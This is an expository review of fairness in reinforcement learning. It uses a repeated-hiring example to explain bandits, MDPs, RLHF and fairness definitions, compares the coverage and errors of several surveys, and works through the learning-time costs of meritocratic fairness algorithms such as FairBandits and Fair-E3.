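# Fairness in reinforcement learning: what the surveys cover and the gaps they identify, including learning from human feedback

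## Reinforcement learning and the basic ideas of fairness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given the right answers, to make a series of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. The program acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts what it does next. Engineers use the method to control robots, share out network capacity, recommend articles and train chatbots, and researchers have tried it on job applications and vaccine allocation. Many of these decisions affect people, and maximising reward does not by itself make the program treat them evenly.

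Most research on fairness in machine learning concerns an easier task than reinforcement learning. A program trains on a fixed set of past cases, then makes one prediction about each person, such as whether a borrower will repay. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, date the study of fairness in reinforcement learning only to 2017. The newer field took some of its definitions of fairness from the work on prediction and others from economics and network engineering.

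### A firm that hires repeatedly

Suppose a firm sees job applicants one at a time and must hire or reject each before seeing the next. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) use hiring as their running example in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, and Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) simulate it in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* with applicants sampled from the Belgian population. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, here the firm's hiring program. The state is the information the agent has when it chooses, which in the simulation is the applicant's features and the make-up of the current team. The action is to hire or reject. The reward is a number that follows each action, such as how much a new employee adds to the team. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and it can involve chance, such as hiring a certain kind of applicant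 70% of the time.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy; Q* is the Q-value when that policy is the best one. Suppose the firm has one vacancy left. Hiring the present applicant brings a reward of 4 and ends the search. Rejecting the applicant brings nothing now, but the firm can expect a return of 5 from next month onwards. With γ = 0.9, hiring has a Q* of 4 and rejecting has a Q* of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the best policy is to reject the applicant. With γ = 0.7, rejecting has a Q* of only 3.5 and the best policy is to hire the same applicant, so the outcome depends on a technical setting that looks neutral.

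In general, Q* satisfies

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′)

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ comes next, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the firm knew R and T, it could calculate the best policy without hiring anyone. Reinforcement learning is for cases where it does not, as Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, explain: the agent has to estimate these values from what happens when it acts.

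A firm finds out how good an employee is only by hiring that person, so it has to choose between exploitation and exploration. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes exploitation as selecting from groups with proven track records, and exploration as selecting from under-represented groups to learn about their quality. The paper's résumé screener ranks candidates by statistical upside potential, so uncertainty about a candidate counts in that candidate's favour. A standard rule of this type scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus, c√(ln t / N), where t is the current round number, N is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and c sets how much the agent explores. Suppose 60 of 100 past hires from one university did well, compared with 2 of 4 from another, and each success counts as a reward of 1. In round 105, with c = 0.2, the scores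 are about 0.64 and 0.72, so the firm hires from the second university, which it knows less about.

Researchers commonly grade such programs by regret, the gap between the best possible performance and the program's actual performance. Low regret is not evidence of fairness. Gajane and colleagues point out that one can easily construct a program that has the best possible regret but treats people unacceptably. The reward in this case reflects the firm's interests and leaves out an applicant's interest in a fair hearing.

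### Bandits and Markov decision processes

In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and its choices do not change the state of the world. The agent learns the reward only of the arm it picked. A firm that chooses each month which of three universities to recruit from faces a bandit problem, provided its choices do not affect how good the graduates are. If the firm reads a résumé before each decision, it faces a contextual bandit problem. The information differs from round to round, but today's decision still does not affect who applies tomorrow.

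A Markov decision process (MDP) drops that restriction. The current state and action determine the probabilities of both the next state and the reward. Hiring an accountant, for example, fills a post and changes what the team lacks, which lowers the value of the next accountant who applies. Bandits are a special case of MDPs, and Nashed and colleagues warn that fairness methods for bandits are hard to extend to general MDPs, where every action also moves the agent to a new state.

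Under the Markov assumption, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only as far as the state records it. This can affect fairness. If the state omits how many men and women the firm has hired, a policy based only on the state cannot correct an imbalance it has built up.

### Several rewards, several agents and learned rewards

A single number is often not enough to express a reward. Reuel and Ma describe two uses for a vector reward, which has several components. Each component can represent an objective, such as the quality of the team or the evenness of hiring, or each can represent a user. Suppose the firm recruits for two departments, and one policy gives them returns of (10, 2) while another gives them (6, 5). Neither policy is better for both departments. To choose between the policies, the firm needs a welfare function, a formula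 that combines the returns of several users into one number. Which formula it should use depends on what it considers fair.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at once in a shared environment. Gajane and colleagues adapt the hiring example by giving each subsidiary of one employer its own hiring process. Each subsidiary's pool of applicants then depends partly on whom the others have already hired, and fairness applies both between subsidiaries and between applicants.

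Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, replaces a hand-written reward with one learned from people's judgements. First, people compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Finally, they train the language model, which acts as the policy, to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A hiring program could learn the same way from managers' choices between two applicants, and any prejudice in those choices could pass into the reward.

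### Societal fairness and resource fairness

Gajane and colleagues divide the field by purpose. Work on societal fairness aims to remove unfavourable treatment based on protected attributes such as race, gender or age. Work on what they call non-societal fairness, or fairness in sharing resources, aims to meet a set constraint on how a system divides something, such as bandwidth between data flows, picture quality between viewers on one connection, or waiting time between drivers at a traffic light. Data flows have no protected attributes or history of discrimination, so an engineer can often treat them as interchangeable and look only at the amounts. But a hiring firm has to ask why two groups differ before it knows whether an equal split would be fair.

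The categories can overlap. The survey counts vaccine allocation as societal, although vaccines are a scarce resource and a person's claim to a dose can depend on their position in a network of contacts.

### Individual and group fairness

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar individuals be treated similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give it an exact form. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task at hand, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x. Then for every pair,

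D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With only two outcomes, hire and reject, one standard choice of D is simply the difference between the two hiring probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the firm hires the first with probability 0.7, it must hire the second with probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

Sharp cut-offs can violate this condition. In the simulation by Cimpean and colleagues, the correct action is to hire anyone whose quality score is at least 0.5. A program that follows this rule perfectly hires an applicant at 0.50 and rejects one at 0.49, which is the largest possible difference in treatment for two nearly identical people. A firm that rejects everybody fully satisfies the condition, because it treats all applicants the same.

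The hard part is choosing the distance d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it and want it open to public debate. Cimpean and colleagues leave gender and nationality out of their distance so that those features cannot justify a difference in treatment. Gajane and colleagues relay a more fundamental objection from Will Fleisher, that deciding which features are relevant already requires a view of what is fair, so the definition risks being circular.

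Group fairness avoids the distance between people and compares a chosen statistic across groups. Write A for the group (0 or 1), Ŷ = 1 for "hired" and Y = 1 for "suitable". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, state the two most common versions. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal hiring rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

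Equal opportunity requires equal hiring rates among the suitable:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Deleting gender from the application form secures neither, because other features can predict it.

*Fairness in AI* (2024) gives the example of a firm with 20 male applicants, 10 of them suitable, and 10 female applicants, 6 of them suitable. If the firm hires 5 of the 10 suitable men, equal opportunity requires it to hire 3 of the 6 suitable women. Two other hiring policies for the same applicants show how much the definitions of fairness can differ.

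| Whom the firm hires | Hiring rate, men / women | Rate among the suitable, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| 5 suitable men, 3 suitable women | 25% / 30% | 50% / 50% |
| All 16 suitable applicants | 50% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| 10 suitable men, 1 suitable and 4 unsuitable women | 50% / 50% | 100% / 17% |

The firm in the middle row makes no errors, yet it fails demographic parity. The firm in the bottom row passes but rejects five of the six suitable women. Hardt and colleagues raise both objections to demographic parity, and note that the second pattern can arise without malice when a firm has little data on one group and chooses among its members almost at random. Equal opportunity places no condition on unsuitable applicants, so the firm in the middle row could also hire all ten unsuitable men and no unsuitable women and still pass. Equalized odds, a stricter condition in the same work, also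 requires equal hiring rates among unsuitable applicants.

Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition guarantees demographic parity between two groups only when the groups are close under the distance d. Cimpean and colleagues found in experiments that neither type of fairness necessarily implies the other.

### Why a test of one decision is incomplete

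These definitions come from problems in which each person gets one decision and the right answer is known. Neither condition holds for a firm that learns as it hires. The firm discovers the quality of the people it hires but not of those it rejects, so its records do not include the number of suitable women it turned away, which is needed to measure equal opportunity. Cimpean and colleagues can calculate this number because their simulator assigns every applicant a true quality score.

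Unfairness can arise during learning, even when the groups are equally good and nobody is prejudiced. Suppose 60% of hires succeed among both men and women. The firm has a long record for men, tries three women, and from then on hires from whichever group has the better record. At least two of the three women fail with probability 0.35, so about a third of such firms stop hiring women after three trials and never get the evidence that would correct their estimate. Each later decision looks defensible, since the firm picks the applicant with the higher estimated reward. Dwork and colleagues describe a related trap, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm selects random members of a group instead of qualified ones and so gives the group a bad record. Exploration can correct a bad estimate, but the people the firm experiments on bear the harm, and a policy that ends up fair does not compensate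 them.

The finished policy can also be unfair in ways that no single decision reveals. A hiring rate can only be measured over many decisions, so Cimpean and colleagues compare groups over a sliding window of recent ones. Small gaps between groups also compound over successive stages. Suppose the firm screens résumés, interviews those who pass and then sets a trial task, and at each stage 50% of the men and 45% of the women go through. An auditor who accepts a pass rate for women up to 10% below that for men will approve all three stages. Over the whole process, 12.5% of men and 9.1% of women get a job, so women's chances are 27% lower than men's.

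Decisions also affect people who have not applied yet. Women who see the firm reject other women may stop applying or skip the training the job requires. If the number of suitable women in next year's pool falls from 6 to 2 while the number of suitable men stays at 10, the firm can satisfy equal opportunity exactly by hiring 5 of the men and 1 of the women, even though it now hires one woman instead of three.

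## What the surveys cover and which gaps they name

Zhang and Liu (2020), in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, sort research on fairness by whether it accounts for decisions that change the population, as when women stop applying to a firm that rejects them. Among later surveys, Gajane and colleagues sort the theory by type of learning problem, and Reuel and Ma sort by definition, application and method. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, cover long-term fairness in machine learning generally, with reinforcement learning as one approach among several.

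### How the surveys divide the field

Zhang and Liu's survey mostly covers prediction programs whose results affect people. It lists 22 works in two tables. In twelve of them, decisions don't change the population, and most of these studies examine how much performance a program loses by satisfying a fairness condition. In the other ten, decisions do change the population, and most of these studies follow two groups through one or more rounds of decisions to see how the gap between them changes. Only two of the ten also require the program to learn a good rule quickly from partial information, which is the usual task in reinforcement learning.

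Zhang and Liu distinguish decisions that affect the population from decisions that do not, and they put decisions that change only the records in the second group. For example, some police software sends more officers to areas with more recorded crime. The officers then record more crime there, and the software sends still more of them. Zhang and Liu place this in the second group because patrols change the records and not the true crime rate. A firm that stops hiring women after a few bad trials has the same problem of skewed records.

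Gajane and colleagues separate practice from theory. They divide the theory into problems with one agent, problems with several agents, long-term effects, and offline learning, in which a program learns from old records, such as ten years of a firm's personnel files, and cannot run new trials. Of the 17 entries in their table of mathematical guarantees, 15 concern bandits, in which decisions do not affect later situations, and two concern MDPs, in which they can. Most of the guarantees therefore do not cover a firm whose hiring decisions change who applies later.

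Their review of applications is also lopsided. They describe work on job interviews, vaccines and face recognition under societal fairness, and list many more applications under resource fairness, including wireless networks, video streaming, air traffic and taxi charging. Recommender systems, which choose the articles or products a person sees, appear under both headings.

Reuel and Ma sort definitions of fairness under eight headings, from welfare functions to rules based on Q-values. None of the headings is demographic parity or equal opportunity, the two group definitions that Zhang and Liu use most. Only one heading is based on comparing people with and without a sensitive attribute, and it concerns service robots, which may respond less readily to some people or stand uncomfortably close to them.

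Gohar and colleagues distinguish four settings in which fairness can change over time. In dynamic modelling, researchers write down how people and decisions affect each other. Delayed impact covers effects that appear only after a lag, such as a change in a borrower's credit score after a loan. Distribution shift means that the population differs from the one the program trained on, for example because a recession changes who applies for loans. In performative prediction, a prediction alters the thing it predicts. They admit that most of these settings overlap, which made the taxonomy hard to build.

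The surveys classify some individual works differently. Lydia Liu and colleagues studied how loans change borrowers' later credit scores, and Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues studied users who leave a service that works badly for them. Zhang and Liu classify both as work on decisions that change the population, while Gohar and colleagues' comparison of methods lists both as work in which decisions have no effect on the environment. Zhang and Liu's classification is better, since a departing user changes the population the program serves.

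### The gaps in each survey

In 2020, Zhang and Liu criticized most studies of fairness methods for assessing only the methods' immediate effects. The three later surveys name a wider range of problems, some in closing lists and some in passing.

| Gap | Gajane and colleagues | Reuel and Ma | Gohar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of definition | Group or individual fairness; little use of social science | No general definition and no procedure for choosing one | Some notions suit only certain applications |
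| Fairness over time | Long-term effects still little studied | Fairness throughout a run, not only at its end | Tension between immediate and long-term fairness |
| Cost to performance | Mostly absent from the theory | A continuing problem | Long-term cost; no agreed benchmarks |
| Use in practice | Few uses aimed at societal fairness | Methods that work across domains; more domains | Complex real-world dynamics |
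| Explanation | Opaque deep-learning systems | – | Explanations that help people over time |
| Membership of several protected groups | Unfairness that group measures miss | – | Very large number of subgroups |
| Language models | – | Learning from human feedback | Conversations of many turns |
| Existing social bias | Whether programs should offset it | – | – |
| Cold start | Poor performance early in learning | – | – |
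| Lower bounds | Missing from most proofs | – | – |
| Deliberate attack | – | Attacks that introduce bias | – |
| Missing demographic data | – | – | Privacy law and limited access |
| Regulation | – | – | Fit with rules on trustworthy AI |

The problems in the top four rows appear in all three surveys, but this is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Reuel and Ma had read the survey by Gajane and colleagues, as had Gohar and colleagues.

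The surveys disagree about whether fairness always lowers performance. Reuel and Ma write that any fair solution will perform worse than an unconstrained one, because it adds constraints or objectives. Gajane and colleagues cite an experimental study that challenges this assumption. Adding a constraint can only lower the best achievable return or leave it unchanged. For example, a firm that hires all 16 suitable applicants and nobody else satisfies equal opportunity without any loss in performance. Reuel and Ma also point out that people who feel unfairly treated may work less well, an effect that a reward based only on output forecasts would not capture.

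The surveys name two gaps in research on fairness over time. Reuel and Ma object that researchers usually treat fairness as a target for the final step, so a program can be unfair at earlier steps and still meet the target. Gohar and colleagues ask whether fairness at every step is compatible with fairness over the whole run. For example, a firm that hires ten men in spring and ten women in autumn hires equal numbers over the year, even though the women wait half a year longer for their jobs.

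Gajane and colleagues want explanations because policymakers distrust systems they cannot inspect, and because explanations have legal weight under European data protection law. Gohar and colleagues want them for rejected applicants, who need to know what to improve before applying again. Advising applicants is harder when the program keeps learning, since advice based on last year's policy may be wrong under this year's.

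Both surveys also discuss unfairness to people who belong to several protected groups at once. Gajane and colleagues warn that a program can pass separate checks on race and gender while treating black women badly. Gohar and colleagues note that checking every combination soon becomes impractical because the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Five attributes with two values each give 32 subgroups, so a firm with 30 applicants would average fewer than one applicant per subgroup.

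Some gaps that only one survey names are just as serious. Most of the proofs that Gajane and colleagues review give an upper bound, which guarantees that a program's regret will not exceed a certain level. Few give a lower bound, which would show that no program meeting the same fairness condition could have regret below a certain level. Without a lower bound, we can't tell whether high regret comes from the fairness condition or from a poor algorithm. The cold start problem is more practical, since a program's poor performance at the beginning harms the early applicants.

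Gajane and colleagues give most space to social bias. They argue that people should not lose benefits because of attributes they had no say in, and that a program should offset existing discrimination based on such attributes. They add that reinforcement learning usually has no outside supervisor to correct a bias during learning. It is difficult to decide which attributes people have a say in. Birthplace, race and caste affect education, for example, even though it looks like a choice. Discrimination can also vary within a single field. According to figures they cite, women in the United States are 57% of college students but 26% of full professors and 23% of university presidents. A program designed to correct unequal admission to college would miss the inequality among professors and presidents.

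Gohar and colleagues raise the problem of missing demographic data, which could block many of the other remedies. A firm that is not allowed to record ethnicity cannot compare hiring rates by ethnicity, let alone train a program to equalise them. Reuel and Ma briefly call for policies that are both fair and robust to attacks, but do not describe a particular attack. For example, a rival might flood the firm with fake applications designed to give one group a bad record.

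Reuel and Ma propose traffic lights as a further application to investigate, although they review several studies of fair traffic-light control earlier in the same survey.

### Definitions chosen without justification

Reuel and Ma mainly criticize the field for using definitions of fairness that are "highly inconsistent", some of them mutually exclusive. They give two reasons. Most researchers work on a single application, such as network scheduling or smart-home devices, and tailor the definition to it. Many definitions also come from other fields, including welfare economics and computer networking, which had not agreed on a general definition either. With no structured way to choose among them, researchers often pick one arbitrarily and do not adequately justify the choice.

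A small calculation shows how two reasonable conditions can collide. Take again the firm at which 10 of 20 men and 6 of 10 women are suitable. Suppose the firm may favour one applicant over another only if that applicant is better, and that suitability is all that matters. It must then hire every suitable applicant with the same probability p and every unsuitable applicant with the same probability q. Demographic parity adds the requirement that

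0.5p + 0.5q = 0.6p + 0.4q

which holds only when p = q. The firm can meet both conditions only by ignoring suitability and hiring by lottery.

Definitions of fairness can differ without conflicting, because they may address different problems. There is no reason to expect one formula to serve both an engineer dividing bandwidth and a recruiter comparing applicants. The criticism that papers choose their definitions arbitrarily is more serious, but Reuel and Ma base it on an informed impression from reading the literature, not on a count of how many papers justify their choice.

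Nashed and colleagues formed a similar impression when they compared research on fairness with research on ethical decision-making. They found that separate communities had each developed their own applications, remedies and ideas of harm, which left a "somewhat fractured landscape".

Reuel and Ma say that a general definition of fairness will probably never exist, because the right one depends on context and compromise, yet they recommend looking for a more general definition or, failing that, a procedure for choosing one. The procedure seems more promising. They mention four axioms that Debmalya Mandal and Jiarui Gan proposed in 2022 for any fairness measure, but say that more work is needed on which measure suits a given problem. Reuel and Ma also suggest letting users state their own expectations of fairness, so that the designer's view is not the only one considered.

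Gajane and colleagues suggest some considerations for such a procedure. They would start with existing social science surveys on which notions of fairness apply in a given field and how much discrimination there is in it, and would also ask whether the benefit is a basic right. For housing, essential health care and basic education, they favour methods that actively remove disparities and provide the benefit to everyone. For positions that need unevenly distributed qualifications, they think a looser standard can be justified, alongside separate efforts to spread the qualifications. These considerations can help a researcher argue for a particular formula, but they don't settle which one to use.

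### How the surveys found their papers

The surveys by Gajane and colleagues, Reuel and Ma, and Gohar and colleagues are closer to narrative reviews, in which the authors choose what to discuss, than to systematic reviews. A systematic review follows a fixed search, states which papers qualify and reports how many it found and rejected. Reuel and Ma describe no search method, and neither does the main text of Gajane and colleagues' survey. When these authors write that "most" work has some feature, they are not reporting a measured proportion.

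Gohar and colleagues describe their search. They started with a handful of well-known papers, chose keywords such as "long-term fairness", "dynamic fairness" and "sequential fairness", looked through the main conferences and followed citations in both directions. They do not report how many papers they found or what they excluded. This kind of search works well for finding papers by researchers who share a vocabulary and cite one another, but it can easily miss work on the same problem under a different name, such as network engineering papers on scheduling.

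Reuel and Ma do not cite Min Wen and colleagues' 2021 work on demographic parity and equal opportunity in MDPs, although Gajane and colleagues had covered it two years earlier. They also leave out Jianfeng Chi and colleagues' work on equalising returns between groups and Lydia Liu and colleagues' study of lending. These omissions help explain why their list of definitions has so little on groups, and they make the list an unreliable guide to what exists. Neither Reuel and Ma nor Gohar and colleagues cite Nashed and colleagues' comparison of the fairness and ethics literatures, which had been available since January 2023.

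Reuel and Ma date the start of research on fairness in reinforcement learning to 2017, but they define bandits as reinforcement learning problems with a single state, and Matthew Joseph and colleagues had published a paper on fair bandits in 2016. Reuel and Ma do not cite that paper, which Gohar and colleagues call seminal.

The surveys also contain errors about the work they do cite:

- Reuel and Ma write that Zhang and Liu leave out bandits, which take up much of the first half of Zhang and Liu's review.
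- Gajane and colleagues present long-term fairness as their own addition to what Zhang and Liu covered, although Zhang and Liu have a long section on it.
- Reuel and Ma list a paper on data traffic in optical networks among studies of road traffic.
- Gohar and colleagues' comparison table gives the wrong fairness measure for a bandit method that their own text describes correctly, as guaranteeing each arm a minimum share of the choices.

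These mistakes don't undermine any survey's main argument, but they are a good reason to check the original paper before relying on a survey's one-line description of it.

Reuel and Ma's survey changed little in peer review. The May 2024 preprint names the same five gaps as the version published in October 2024 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. The published version adds quotation marks and citations to wording that the preprint had paraphrased closely, and corrects the permitted range of a parameter in one formula.

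It adds one mistake. In describing a rule for dividing recommendations between groups, Reuel and Ma now define "Nash solution" as a set of decisions from which no agent has an incentive to deviate, which is a Nash equilibrium. The rule maximises a weighted sum of logarithms, which corresponds to John Nash's bargaining solution, a way of dividing a benefit between parties.

### Learning from human feedback, in 2024 and since

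Of the four surveys, only Reuel and Ma's names RLHF as a gap. They say too little research has examined who gives the feedback, how developers combine differing preferences, and whether the finished model is fair. Apart from a general survey of RLHF, they cite only three works in support: a conceptual study of how RLHF could affect society, a theoretical paper on learning from several parties, and a training method that aims to help the worst-served group of users. They report that this method had so far been tried only on synthetic preferences.

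The theoretical paper and the training method date from February and March 2024, a few months before the preprint. Reuel and Ma left the passage unchanged for publication in October. Their assessment therefore describes the literature as they knew it in spring 2024, when it was just starting to grow. Because they do not say how they searched, the three citations could mean either that little work existed or that they found only part of it.

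Gohar and colleagues say that existing notions of long-term fairness apply only to data in tables, such as a list of applicants with their features. Conversations with language models do not fit that format. Users steer a model through repeated feedback, sometimes strategically, and testing single answers would miss bias that builds up over many turns. The newest work they cite dates from January 2024, so their list of gaps reflects an early stage of the research.

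*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a more recent survey written for statisticians, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, meaning that people differ in what they prefer. The research agenda in its introduction includes heterogeneity, uncertainty and robustness, but not fairness. Progress on heterogeneity would help with fairness, because developers cannot weigh preferences they have not measured. The survey gives developers tools for estimating preferences, but even with a perfect estimate of what each group prefers, they would need a view of what is fair to decide whose preference the model should follow when the groups disagree.

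## Merit-based fairness between actions

The simplest view of fairness is that a program may favour one option over another only if that option is better, as measured by the reward. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) formally defined this idea, called meritocratic fairness, for bandits. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2017), which shares its title with Reuel and Ma's later survey, extended it to MDPs. The best policy can always satisfy this condition, but the condition can make that policy far slower to learn.

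### Equal treatment until the evidence is in

Let μᵢ be the expected reward of arm i, and let πₜ(i) be the probability that the program picks that arm in round t. The program is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of arms,

πₜ(i) > πₜ(j) only if μᵢ > μⱼ

In a contextual bandit, each applicant's expected reward given their features takes the place of μ. The condition protects individuals, so a firm may still hire more often from one population than from another.

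This condition is hard to meet because it applies from the first round and refers to the true expected rewards, which the program does not know. For the firm that knows one university well and another from only four hires, the exploration rule described earlier picks the less familiar university with certainty. That is unfair if its graduates are worse, while picking the familiar one with certainty is unfair if they are better. The firm must therefore choose between them with equal probability until it has enough evidence to rank them.

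FairBandits, the algorithm that Joseph and colleagues propose, puts a confidence interval around each arm's estimated reward and gives equal probability to arms whose intervals overlap. Suppose the intervals for three universities are 0.55–0.75, 0.45–0.60 and 0.30–0.50. The firm can be confident that the first university is better than the third. But the first interval overlaps the second, and the second overlaps the third, so the firm must choose all three with equal probability. The algorithm permanently drops any arms that are no longer linked by such a chain of overlaps to the arm with the highest upper limit.

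The algorithm's intervals can take a long time to separate. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, and δ is 0.05, they typically separate after about 4,500 hires from each university. By then the firm has about 450 fewer successful hires than if it had recruited only from the better one. If the rates are 51% and 50%, separation takes about 1.3 million hires across both universities.

### How much slower learning becomes

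Over T rounds with k arms, FairBandits has a regret of at most a constant times

√(k³ T ln(Tk/δ))

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over T rounds can never exceed T. With k arms, this guarantee improves on that limit only when T is well above k³, which is a million for 100 arms. Without the fairness condition, standard algorithms have a useful guarantee after about k rounds.

A better algorithm would not help much, because Joseph and colleagues prove that on some problems every fair algorithm loses a constant amount per round for at least on the order of k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. In their construction, the possible expected rewards are 1/(3k) apart, and each arm gets one of two adjacent values at random, so it has a one-in-four chance of matching the next arm. Telling the two values apart takes on the order of k² observations of an arm. Until then, a fair algorithm has to choose evenly among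 all k arms, so observing any one of them k² times takes about k³ rounds.

When the program also sees features, the number of rounds fair learning needs depends on how the features determine the reward. Joseph and colleagues relate this number to "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a program must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". Fair learning is fast only where such a program rarely has to answer "I don't know". If the reward is a linear function of the features, the number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of features. If an applicant succeeds only by meeting every requirement on an unknown list, such as a degree and a clean driving record, the growth can be exponential, although the same problem is easy without the fairness condition.

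The later paper *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) reduced the growth of regret for linear rewards from T^(4/5) to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also dropped the unrealistic assumption that exactly one applicant from each group arrives in each round and the firm hires exactly one of them.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, found that fairness increases regret much less under stronger assumptions. Their fairness condition covers every context that could occur, including those that never do. For linear rewards, they prove that the lowest worst-case regret a fair algorithm can achieve over T rounds grows as log² T, and their algorithm attains this rate. Without the fairness condition, the lowest achievable rate is log T. At a million rounds, ln T is about 14,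 so fairness multiplies regret by roughly 14, up to constant factors.

Zhang and Wang's rates, however, depend on contexts arriving at random from a fixed distribution, near-ties being rare, and each arm being clearly the best in some share of contexts, so that informative rounds keep occurring. The rates also describe growth over time for a fixed set of arms. The k³ bound still holds because the problems used to prove it consist almost entirely of near-ties.

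This definition of fairness requires uniform exploration, but not every definition does. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) shows that exploring all arms equally is wasteful when fairness is defined by a welfare function.

### Comparing long-term rewards in an MDP

In an MDP, the immediate reward is a poor measure of an action's merit. A condition based on immediate rewards would prevent the firm with one vacancy, in the earlier example, from favouring rejection, even when waiting for a better applicant was the best policy. Jabbari and colleagues therefore compare Q*-values. Write π(a | s) for the probability of choosing action a in state s, given everything the program has seen so far. With high probability, in every round and every state,

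if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then π(a | s) ≥ π(a′ | s)

Two actions with equal Q*-values must therefore have equal probabilities. Jabbari and colleagues also define two relaxations, each with a tolerance α. Approximate-choice fairness allows a small difference in probability:

if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then π(a | s) ≥ π(a′ | s) − α

Approximate-action fairness ignores small differences in quality:

if Q*(s, a) > Q*(s, a′) + α, then π(a | s) ≥ π(a′ | s)

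Suppose two actions have Q*-values of 4.5 and 4.4, and α is 0.2. Under the exact condition, the program may choose the worse action at most half the time. Approximate-choice fairness raises the limit to 60%, and approximate-action fairness lets it choose the worse action every time.

Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of n states to show how the exact condition slows learning. In each state, "right" advances to the next state and "left" returns to the start; in the last state, "right" stays there. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, all actions are equally good and a fair program must always choose between them with equal probability. If it gives 1, "right" is better in every state. The program can't distinguish these cases until it reaches the last state, so it must choose left or right with equal probability at every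 step on the way.

With 20 states, the program needs 19 "rights" in a row. Let E(m) be the expected number of steps needed to get m in a row. After m − 1 in a row, the program takes one more step and half the time lands back at the start, so

E(m) = 2 (E(m − 1) + 1)

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives E(19) = 2²⁰ − 2, or about 1.05 million steps. A program with no restrictions on exploration would get there in 19. Each extra state roughly doubles the number of steps. With k actions, only one of which advances, the number grows as kⁿ, whereas ordinary algorithms can learn a near-optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in n.

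Approximate-choice fairness makes learning faster but doesn't solve the problem. With α = 0.1, the program can choose "right" 55% of the time and reaches the end of the 20-state chain after about 190,000 steps on average. Each extra state still multiplies the average number of steps by about 1.8.

### How Fair-E³ works

Approximate-action fairness removes the exponential dependence on the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with an algorithm called Fair-E³, which sorts states into known and unknown.

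1. In an unknown state, the program takes a run of uniformly random actions. Random choice is always fair, since it favours nothing.
2. A state becomes known after enough of these runs to estimate its reward, where each action leads and the Q*-value of each action.
3. In known states, the program rules out every action whose estimated Q*-value is too far below the best. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions satisfies approximate-action fairness.
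4. From the remaining actions, it computes one policy for reaching an unknown state quickly and another for collecting reward in the known states. It follows the exploring policy if that has a good enough chance of success, and otherwise the rewarding one.

An ordinary algorithm can treat a state as known once it has good estimates of the reward and the transitions. Fair-E³ also needs accurate Q*-values before it may favour any action, which causes the remaining exponential growth in its learning time. An action's Q*-value depends on what the best later actions would earn, but while the algorithm can act only at random, it follows any particular sequence of H actions with probability 1/k^H. The discount factor γ determines how long the sequence must be, because the number of steps that matter grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts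 for only 0.003% of its value, so the algorithm can ignore rewards that far away.

Apart from constants and logarithms, Fair-E³ comes close to the best performance after

T* n⁵ k^(1/(1−γ)+5) / (min{α⁴, ε⁴} ε² (1−γ)¹²)

steps, where ε sets the permitted shortfall and T* measures how long the best policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. With two actions, the factor k^(1/(1−γ)) is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that every algorithm with approximate-action fairness must pay an exponential cost of this kind.

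The guarantee limits how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, but it is no use for small problems. For the 20-state chain with γ = 0.9, the terms in n, k and γ alone multiply to about 10²³, far more than the million steps that coin tossing needs. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise the formula, so the algorithm may do much better in practice. The newer bandit results do not affect these lower bounds, because in a bandit problem no action can send the program back to the start.

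### Other ways to divide choices between arms

Meritocratic fairness limits only which arm the algorithm may favour, so it allows the algorithm to choose the best arm every time. Several related notions also limit how much the algorithm may favour an arm.

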